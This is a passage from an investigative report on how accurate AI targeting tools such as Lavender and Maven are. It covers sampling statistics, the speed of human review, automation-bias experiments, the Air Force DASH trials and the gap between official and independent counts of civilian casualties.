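95% interval = 10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300) = 10% ± 3.4 percentage points

That is 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to about 3,000 to 4,400. The interval reflects only chance in which names the checkers drew, not errors from a loose definition of membership or from checkers who repeated the software's mistakes.

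The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on the home of a correctly identified militant could still kill his family.

A list can contain this many errors even if the software correctly excludes nearly every civilian. Gaza has more than two million residents. If about 40,000 of two million people were members of armed groups, 3,700 wrong names would mean a false positive rate of only 0.19%. This is the same base-rate effect as with the launcher detector.

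### Lowering the threshold

The 3,700 figure also assumes that the checkers sampled the same list of 37,000, which they may not have done. Abraham's sources said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative.

If higher scores really do indicate a greater chance of membership, then people just below the old threshold are less likely to be members than those above it. Adding them lowers the precision of the whole list. The numbers below are invented, but the effect is general:

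| Part of the list | Names | Members | Non-members | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold at the time of the check | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by lowering the threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Whole list afterwards | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

The army would find 10,200 more militants, which is a military gain, but it would also mark 6,800 more people who were not militants. An officer who still quoted the 90% figure would overstate the accuracy of the whole list, and of the new names even more. To correct the figure, the checkers would need to draw a new sample from the added names, and the published accounts of Lavender don't mention one.

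The army was under pressure for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000. This pressure shows why an officer might have wanted to lower Lavender's threshold, but the totals cover targets of every kind, so they don't show that anyone did.

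Precision could also have fallen with the threshold unchanged. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. Human Rights Watch notes that he listed repeatedly changing phones or addresses among the possible signs of suspicion. On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used those signs, but if it did, displaced civilians would have begun to resemble militants, and a check made a week or so later would have caught only the start of the change. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no evidence of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

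### Twenty seconds for each name

Human review could have removed many of the errors. But Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats testimony from one intelligence source who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".

The sources said reviewers mainly confirmed that the target was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check is quick and sensible, but it cannot catch a man who was marked by mistake. If women made up a fifth of the 3,700 wrong names, the check would remove 740 and leave about 8% of the remaining list wrong.

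One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours. An average result for a sample of several hundred names doesn't show which of the others are wrong, though an army at war might see the sample check as a reasonable way to save that work.

The official procedure is much more demanding. A trained analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike after weighing legal, humanitarian and other considerations. The IDF also requires a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

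Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the sources describe what they did. An analyst who took 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male could still sign the form as the person who identified him, but that check would fall far short of the independent examination the rules require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and discusses whether a second vetting followed the machine's output.

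The army could answer much of that with its own records. If the sample result was right, reviewers who caught most of the errors would have rejected close to one name in ten. A rejection rate near zero would support the source who called himself a stamp of approval.

### Membership and lawful attack

Correctly identifying a person does not establish that the army may attack them. The IDF holds that members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, are lawful targets, as are people who take a direct part in hostilities. Other civilians are not. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) describes the three-part test for direct participation that the International Committee of the Red Cross set out in 2009. The act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against the other.

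The same Red Cross guidance counts people as members of an armed group only if their continuing role is to fight, so a recruiter or financier normally remains a civilian. Some governments reject this definition as too narrow. Under either view, a man who regularly fires rockets for Hamas is a lawful target, and a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll is not unless he joins the fighting. The two views can differ on someone who only keeps the military wing's accounts. A model trained on links to Hamas may give all three people high scores, since they may share contacts and chat groups.

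Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, whereas a suspicion score can create the opposite presumption. The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Even if it did, the 90% figure would be a poor guide because it is an average for the whole list, and a commander deciding about one man needs the evidence about him. In the example above, the names added by lowering the threshold had only a 60% chance of being right.

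A strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful, for instance if the expected harm to his family is excessive. According to the sources, the manual check tested only whether the names were linked to Hamas.

### Testimony and replies since 2025

In May 2025 journalists obtained figures from an Israeli military intelligence database that named 34,973 people as Hamas operatives and 12,702 as members of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them and classed 7,330 of those deaths as certain. (The 83% concerns the overall death toll and is not an error rate for Lavender.)

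An investigator with access to a database like this could help test Lavender by counting how many of its 37,000 names also appear there based on separate intelligence. If analysts had copied a name from Lavender into the database, a match would not be evidence that Lavender was right. There is no public comparison of the two lists.

*NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, added more testimony. The film is named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, and its directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Screen Daily reports that the film describes a "15% error rate" as acceptable. Screen Daily doesn't link that percentage to Lavender, and it is a rate officers would tolerate rather than one they measured. If it did apply to the 37,000 names, it would amount to 5,550 people.

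+972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) reports that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. Checking names could not detect that kind of error. Human Rights Watch had already warned about one possible cause, which is that phone data alone could not reliably establish where someone was. It also confirmed that Israel uses a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place.

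Abraham told Screen Daily that the army killed civilians knowingly, so errors are not the main issue. Ben Daniel argues that a more precise system can lead to more deaths by making many more attacks possible. If they are right, making Lavender perfectly accurate would not have resolved their main objection.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations and at first questioned whether anyone could verify that the witnesses had served. Later in September, a military official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had worked only in the first (*IDF*, 2026). This is a fair objection to their claims about weapons and expected civilian casualties, which others assess later, but a weaker one to their claims about identifying targets, because the IDF itself says intelligence staff do that work.

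*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces the seven-point rebuttal that the military issued on 1 October. The military said that AI had "never independently selected targets" and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them. It also said that its assessments after strikes had led it to review hundreds of incidents, but the rebuttal did not break these down by cause.

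The official account of Lavender, updated on 19 October, says the tools reduce the risk of errors and can't be the sole basis for choosing a target "regardless of how accurate they are". It gives no error rate and does not mention the sample check. If analysts followed that rule, the most useful figure would be the share of names that were correct after their review, which the IDF has not published either.

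## Human review under time pressure

Officials who defend imperfect targeting software usually point to the people who check its output. The number of errors these reviewers catch depends partly on how much time they have for each target.

The 18th Airborne Corps's figures give a rough idea of the pace. If 20 people make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, each decision gets an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. There is no public record of a unit working that fast. The estimate combines 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco describes as a goal of Army leaders, with a team size of about 20 from an exercise.

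The goal covers "choosing and dismissing targets", so rejected candidates also count toward it. That makes the pace less alarming, because a reviewer can dismiss an obvious shadow almost immediately. If 800 of the 1,000 candidates took five seconds each, the team would have nearly six minutes for each of the other 200. But a commander who had to approve all 200 personally would have only 18 seconds for each.

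Software can speed up targeting without shortening human review. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). These claims are compatible because much of the old delay came from collecting data, seeking permission and matching munitions by hand. Staff could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to process more targets.

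The journalist Katrina Manson's reporting suggests that the military is processing more targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said the Maven Smart System could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The number of reviewers isn't public. If 20 were on duty around the clock, they would have under six minutes per target at full capacity, down from about 29. Manson thinks the ability to verify targets is quietly eroding.

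The officer who described his work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." was an Army artillery targeter who had started out sceptical. He had little idea why the software flagged each item. His account is good evidence that he worked quickly but weak evidence that he made mistakes, since quick agreement is reasonable if the picture plainly shows a tank. Judging his review would require knowing how many flags he rejected and how many of those he accepted were wrong.

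### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has compared people working with and without AI in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At two-week events in Las Vegas, companies and a military coding team build software alongside air battle managers, the specialists who direct aircraft in combat. The battle managers then use the software in a simulated battle. Most of the published results come from articles by Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs.

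| Experiment | What the software proposed | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Possible actions against an object | Decisions seven times faster | Errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Weapons to use against a target | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with humans; one case of 70% validity |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full plans of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
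| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| Latest DASH, 2026 | Help with ambiguous problems | No figure | No figure |

In the first experiment, US and Canadian battle managers fought one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software produced three times as many valid answers as the people did. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the unaided round came first. If the software's error rate was on par with the people's, it also produced about three times as many wrong answers, which someone had to reject.

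The volume grew in DASH 2, where seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. The department also says one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so the higher figure is a projection. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

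Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious than the press release. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He thought a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, and said two weeks was too short to build in proper safeguards.

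His account is consistent with the official one. Software can match human accuracy and still propose many unusable plans, especially if humans also propose many. An operator who knows the day's weather will probably catch the infrared mistake in a single plan, but may well miss it in the 300th.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive figures. Six companies and a military team built tools to generate complete plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft, for American, British and Canadian operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. It gives no score for the average tool or the best human crew, and doesn't say who judged the plans or how many they scored. Picking the best of seven tools tends to inflate the score, as it may have done when the Maven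 team chose algorithms for Ukraine. The 48% is surprisingly low for trained operators, so the scenario may have been very hard or the scoring strict.

The organisers observed no hallucinations, which they defined as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described. One American lieutenant said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

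In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools from the first three experiments into one process, MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said his team had needed up to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). A validity figure would be especially useful here because errors compound from one step to the next.

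*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers the most recent round in September, in which a Space Force officer led the crew and software measured the crew's performance in real time. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle, but gives no results for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experimenters were moving towards problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they will make a single validity score harder to define.

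These experiments mostly measure the quality of plans, not target recognition. Like the older weaponeering tools, the DASH 2 software took the target's identity as given, so a plan could score as valid even if the building was a school. Scoring a plan also requires a judgement about what would happen in a war. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that, apart from those based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

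The published results also don't include how often operators accepted a bad proposal, which is the most important figure for human review. The organisers could calculate it from the same experiments by comparing the plans operators chose with the judges' verdicts.

### Experiments on automation bias

The best recent evidence on military reviewers comes from a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an opinion, and participants could change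 their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did. The rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the paper's text, and 14% and 23% in its tables, but the ratio is similar. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

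Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help people judge when to trust it, which is encouraging for armies that train their reviewers. The cadets they studied knew more about AI and were less convinced that it was more accurate than humans. In an earlier survey of 9,000 adults by two of the same researchers, people who knew a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it, while those who knew more relied on it more sensibly.

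But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, who could have scored 50% by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so skill at the task may explain much of the difference. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and many people gained experience with AI in between. The researchers say they can't prove that training caused the difference.

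The experimenters also told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still going on. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still going on. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and it would be sensible if the description were true, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. An army that tells its analysts a detector is 90% accurate may therefore lead them to review its output less carefully, even when the figure comes from the wrong conditions and they most need to be careful.

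An older experiment found much stronger deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

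When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. These figures imply that they reversed about half of their correct answers and about seven in ten of their wrong ones. They were therefore using some judgement, but they deferred far too often to a robot whose advice was uninformative. The most confident people were less likely to change their minds.

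Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create a sense of grave stakes, not to copy military procedure, and real analysts can usually look at the picture again. That may be one reason the cadets and the public in the aircraft study deferred less, although the rates aren't directly comparable because Holbrook's team counted only disagreements, while Kahn's counted every trial with advice. Participants in the robot study also had unlimited time to think before answering, but they lacked evidence, and more time would not have supplied it.

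Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to study the next one closely, so each error may become more dangerous as the detector's errors become rarer.

People can also reject good advice. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. A force that trains its staff only to distrust software could cause more such accidents.

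### What a second check adds

A second check reduces errors only to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Suppose the software misjudges a share *m* of all objects and the reviewer misjudges a share *r*. The share that both get wrong is:

both wrong = m × r + ρ × √(m(1 − m) × r(1 − r))

Here ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, ρ is zero and both are wrong on 1% of objects. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 10%, and the review removes no errors.

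The launcher detector shows how this happens in practice. It flagged 90 real launchers and 99 other objects. Suppose 39 of those other objects are visible mistakes, such as tractors and shadows, and 60 are plywood decoys that look just like launchers from above. A reviewer who sees only the detector's image catches 90% of the visible mistakes but 10% of the decoys. Another reviewer also has evidence the detector did not use, such as a heat image showing whether the engine has been running, and catches 90% of both. To keep the example simple, both reviewers approve every real launcher:

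| | Before review | After review of the same image | After review with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistakes on the list | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoys on the list | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Real launchers on the list | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 48% | 61% | 90% |

Both reviewers would get the same excellent score in a test that used only tractors and shadows as false targets. Adding more reviewers of the same image helps little. Even if each new reviewer caught a tenth of the remaining decoys, about 44 would still be on the list after three reviews. An armed force could truthfully report that three people had approved each target, even though none of them could tell a decoy from a launcher.

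Reviewers can also start making the same mistakes as the software because they learn from it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. An analyst who has worked with a detector for months may therefore no longer be an independent check on it, even when reviewing images without its labels. The same problem affects ground truth if that analyst later labels images for a test.

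### Ways to improve the check

The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias research that found the most effective designs push users to question the software's output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a box labeled "launcher, 94%" with a highlighted gun barrel may persuade a reviewer without giving him anything new to check.

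Independent evidence may not exist. Cloud can block a second camera, and the enemy may stay off the radio. A commander then has to choose between waiting and acting on one source. The software could at least show whether a proposal has independent support by listing its sources and marking those the detector had already used.

Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the software's. This would stop the label from shaping their first impression, but the robot experiment suggests it isn't enough by itself. Participants there committed to an answer first and still abandoned it in most disagreements. A safer rule would send each disagreement to another person who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. Recording answers first would also slow the work, because reviewers would have to search images themselves instead of glancing at flags, so a busy unit might do it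 only for a sample.

Testers can plant false flags during development, and a unit could do the same in service to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners already do something similar, inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. If a team handling 1,000 candidates an hour received 50 planted ones, it would have a useful estimate of its catch rate within the hour. Catching 45 of them would put the true rate between roughly 78% and 97%. Judging each of the team's 20 reviewers that precisely would take about 20 hours, since each would see only two or three planted candidates an hour.

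The planted targets have to be as convincing as the enemy's decoys, or the test will measure only how well reviewers catch easy mistakes, such as a tractor marked as a target. In a live system, a planted target that reviewers approved could lead to a real strike. An armed force would need a reliable automatic block on planted targets, and might prefer to run the test in exercises first. Reviewers would probably be more alert in an exercise, so they would score a little higher than they would in live operations.

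Logging rejection rates takes less work. The Maven Smart System already passes requests up the chain of command and can store battle damage assessments, so it could presumably record who rejected each proposal, when, and how long they had looked at it. In the launcher example, a reviewer who caught nine in ten false flags and kept every real launcher would reject 89 of 189 proposals, or 47%. As with Lavender, a rate near zero would be a warning. A normal rate is less informative, because someone who rejected proposals at random could also reach 47%, so the unit would still have to investigate a sample of both accepted and rejected targets.

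Probasco and colleagues recommend a similar system of records. They want units to document the software's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already report accidents, and to share performance data with testers. People involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam on the software, and units would need regular recertification. These recommendations are sensible, but they are not trial results. An exam might teach analysts what automation bias is without making them less prone to it when they are tired.

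Minimum review times are the simplest rule and have the least direct evidence behind them. A five-minute minimum would rule out the 20-second checks that an Israeli source described in Gaza, an account Kahn and colleagues think is probably wrong. But the experiments suggest that extra time helps only if reviewers have more to examine. Otherwise, they may decide to approve the target after 20 seconds and wait out the remaining time.

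The rule would require fewer extra staff than its opponents might expect. Twenty people who spent five minutes on each candidate could review 240 an hour. Reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 84 people on duty, while the 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison is rough because that cell did much more than review. Still, it suggests that an army could make up for slower review with a modest number of extra analysts and keep most of the software's speed.

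The serious objection is that people also die because of delay. A launcher that survives five more minutes may fire at a city, and troops under attack can't wait for a second sensor. Kraus reports a related argument from a Maven team member, who wrote that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. The team member may be right that software can spot civilians whom people miss, but that supports using it to check human decisions, not approving its own proposals more quickly.

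The harm from delay also varies greatly between targets. Five minutes may be too long to wait when a launcher is preparing to fire. For a warehouse that has been on a target list for months, even a day's delay would usually matter little, and an analyst could use it to look for recent pictures and find out who works there. Commanders could set a short time limit for reviewing urgent threats and a much longer one for fixed buildings. They would have to define urgency in advance, since a staff under pressure to produce targets could otherwise classify every target as urgent.

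## What strike records show about error rates

Reviewers will approve some bad targets however much time they have, and one way to count those mistakes is to find out what the strikes hit. Armed forces already make battle damage assessments and civilian harm assessments, which examine whether an attack killed or injured civilians. Neither is meant to measure the accuracy of targeting software, and both are poor ground truth for it.

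### How armed forces assess a strike

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three stages. After a strike aimed at a missile launcher, for example, analysts first use video or satellite images to estimate the physical damage. They then judge whether the launcher can still fire, and finally how its loss affects the enemy's missile force as a whole. Because the main purpose is to decide whether to attack again, analysts can mistake a burnt-out tractor in the right place for the launcher.

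A civilian harm assessment usually starts with an allegation from a journalist, a relative or a monitoring group, though units sometimes report their own mistakes. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, describes the procedure. Staff first look for a US operation that matches the time and place of the reported harm. If they find none, the case may end there. If they find one, assessors examine planning records, surveillance video, intelligence and outside reports, and sometimes interview witnesses. Units directly involved in the strike can't assess it. A commander has to approve the result and can send it back.

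The standard of proof is that US operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to acknowledge a death, but it works badly for estimating a total. Suppose assessors examine ten allegations, each with a 40% chance of being true given the evidence. About four are probably true, but the official total is zero. If each had a 60% chance, the official total would be ten, although only about six would probably be true. The department acknowledges that information from military operations is often missing or incomplete, so undercounting is probably the more common error.

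### Evidence that strikes destroy or never produce

An explosion can destroy the evidence of what the target was. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw only the detector's image left 148 objects on the list: 90 launchers, 54 plywood decoys and four other mistakes, a precision of 61%. Suppose the force strikes all 148, and half of the decoys burn so thoroughly that analysts count them as launchers. The strike records would then list 117 launchers, an apparent precision of 79%. An explosion can also add evidence, since a fueled launcher may blow up a second time and a plywood decoy won't.

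Strike records also omit everything nobody attacked. The reviewers rejected 41 of the detector's flags, and if any of those had been a real launcher, no strike would have revealed it. The ten launchers the detector missed would remain unknown unless somebody found them another way, for example when they fired. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious, they learn how often a suspicious scan means cancer, but little about the cancers the scans missed. Similarly, strike records can at best give the precision of an approved list, but not recall or the false positive rate.

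Assessors may also repeat the attacker's mistake, because they often rely on the intelligence that led to the strike to decide who the dead were. They have to decide this because the official count excludes people who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities. The Intercept (2019) criticised a US Africa Command assessment that classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although he apparently wasn't even "associated with al Shabaab", the Somali armed group. The command cited "circumstantial factors" without explaining them. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If they are right, looser standards could increase the number of mistakes while reducing the share that is recorded.

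### Official and independent counts

Investigators who interview witnesses or collect local reports have often found more civilian deaths than the military has. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Amnesty International then investigated five strikes and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians. The Intercept reports that the 14 included three men who had gone to irrigate farmland in November 2017.

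Airwars, a group that compiles casualty records mainly from local sources, has published counts that can be set beside the official ones:

| Place and period | Civilian deaths the US accepted | Airwars' count |
|---|---|---|
| Deir Ezzor campaign, Syria | Under 30 | At least 695 |
| Somalia, 2007–2025 | 5 | 91–167 |
| Yemen campaign, spring 2025 | 153 | At least 224 |
| Sanaa, Yemen, 6 April 2025 | 5 | 3–4 |
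| Ras Isa port, Yemen, 17 April 2025 | 80 | At least 84 |

The share of reported civilian deaths that the United States accepted varies greatly between campaigns. Airwars calculates that the United States accepted about 3% of Airwars's own minimum estimate for Deir Ezzor, but more than a third of the deaths alleged in the battle of Mosul.

Much of the gap comes from incidents missing from the official list, as the Yemen figures show. In seven weeks, US forces made more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The counts for the two strikes in the table are close, and the official count is higher for Sanaa. But the military accepted that it had harmed civilians in only three incidents, whereas Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) documents deaths in at least 30. The share of strikes that killed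 civilians would be 0.3% based on the official list and 3% based on Airwars' list.

Assessors have not yet decided another 15 Yemen cases. One official told The Intercept (2026) that this backlog "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran". The Pentagon centre that develops ways to prevent civilian deaths had shrunk from 40 permanent staff to nine by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Thairath Online.

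Official casualty figures can be hard to use even for a completed case. For the strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April 2025, the Department of War's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the two numbers. The totals match the table, so the text is probably wrong. The assessors did not interview witnesses or visit any of the three sites because the area was contested. They had done both for a 2018 ground operation in Iraq, in which the department now accepts that US forces killed eight civilians.

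Findings can also change years later. On 1 April 2018 a US strike near El Burr in Somalia hit a vehicle, and the military announced that it had killed five terrorists. After a year of denials, it accepted that the dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. In 2025 the military reviewed the footage again with new methods, held more interviews and added a teenage boy to the civilian dead. A researcher relying on the military's findings would therefore have counted no civilian deaths in 2018, two in 2019 and three in 2025.

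A count of civilian deaths doesn't measure targeting errors. Most of the people who died at Ras Isa worked at the port, which was the intended target, so the software and the analysts may have identified everything correctly. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants investigators to examine the strike as a possible war crime, which is a question about the decision to attack the port and the harm to the people there. An identification error can also harm no one, as when a missile destroys an empty tractor, and such an error will almost never appear in a civilian harm report.

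### The strikes of 2 February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack had killed three American service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she stressed that her colleagues used the software to find possible targets, not to verify them, and that a person checked every step. She added that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

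One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. In December 2024 the US-led coalition acknowledged two civilian deaths from that night's strikes but did not say how many were in al-Qaim and how many were at a site in Syria. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) listed one death, in al-Qaim. The report says that airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike in good weather, but that the unit involved did not visit the site or interview witnesses.

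The independent evidence is uncertain too. Most of the sources Airwars collected described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia brigade, so Airwars originally included him only in its maximum estimate. A journalist establishing ground truth for this strike would have to weigh local posts, a militia's statement and an American assessment made from the air.

In March 2026, Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had contributed to the error. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

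The first reply could be true but uninformative. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets. If such a file doesn't mention AI, that doesn't show that nobody used it.

The second reply is harder to explain, because Central Command's announcement counted the strikes in Iraq among the more than 85 targets. The car may have been a late addition. An unnamed American official said at the time that the aircraft had also hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began, but no official has said the car was one of them. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implies the military isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. It is also possible that the records exist but the spokesperson's office couldn't search them.

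Without those records, nobody can calculate an error rate. The calculation needs the number of strikes that used the software and the number of those that went wrong. If the al-Qaim strike counts as the night's only error and the total is exactly 85, the result depends entirely on what one assumes about Maven:

| Assumption | Strikes using Maven | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
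| Maven contributed to every strike | 85 | 1 | 1.2% |
| It contributed to ten, including al-Qaim | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| It contributed to every strike except al-Qaim | 84 | 0 | 0% |

It is unclear whether Maven contributed to even the single error, because the official account doesn't identify the car's owner or explain why the military attacked it. If the car held a militia's rockets and planners failed to notice al-Rawi, any flag on the car was correct and the mistake came later. If someone mistook an ordinary car for a military vehicle, Maven may have contributed to the error.

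A useful log would record whether the software proposed each target, which version proposed it, what other evidence supported the proposal and what assessors later found. It would also have to include assessors' findings for strikes planned without the software, since a 5% error rate could be better or worse than the rate for those strikes. The strike database behind the older weaponeering tools could presumably hold these extra entries.

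### A correct detection at Barisha

The public sometimes learns about AI's role years after a strike. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

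The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. Before then, anyone comparing strikes with and without AI would probably have counted this one among those without it.

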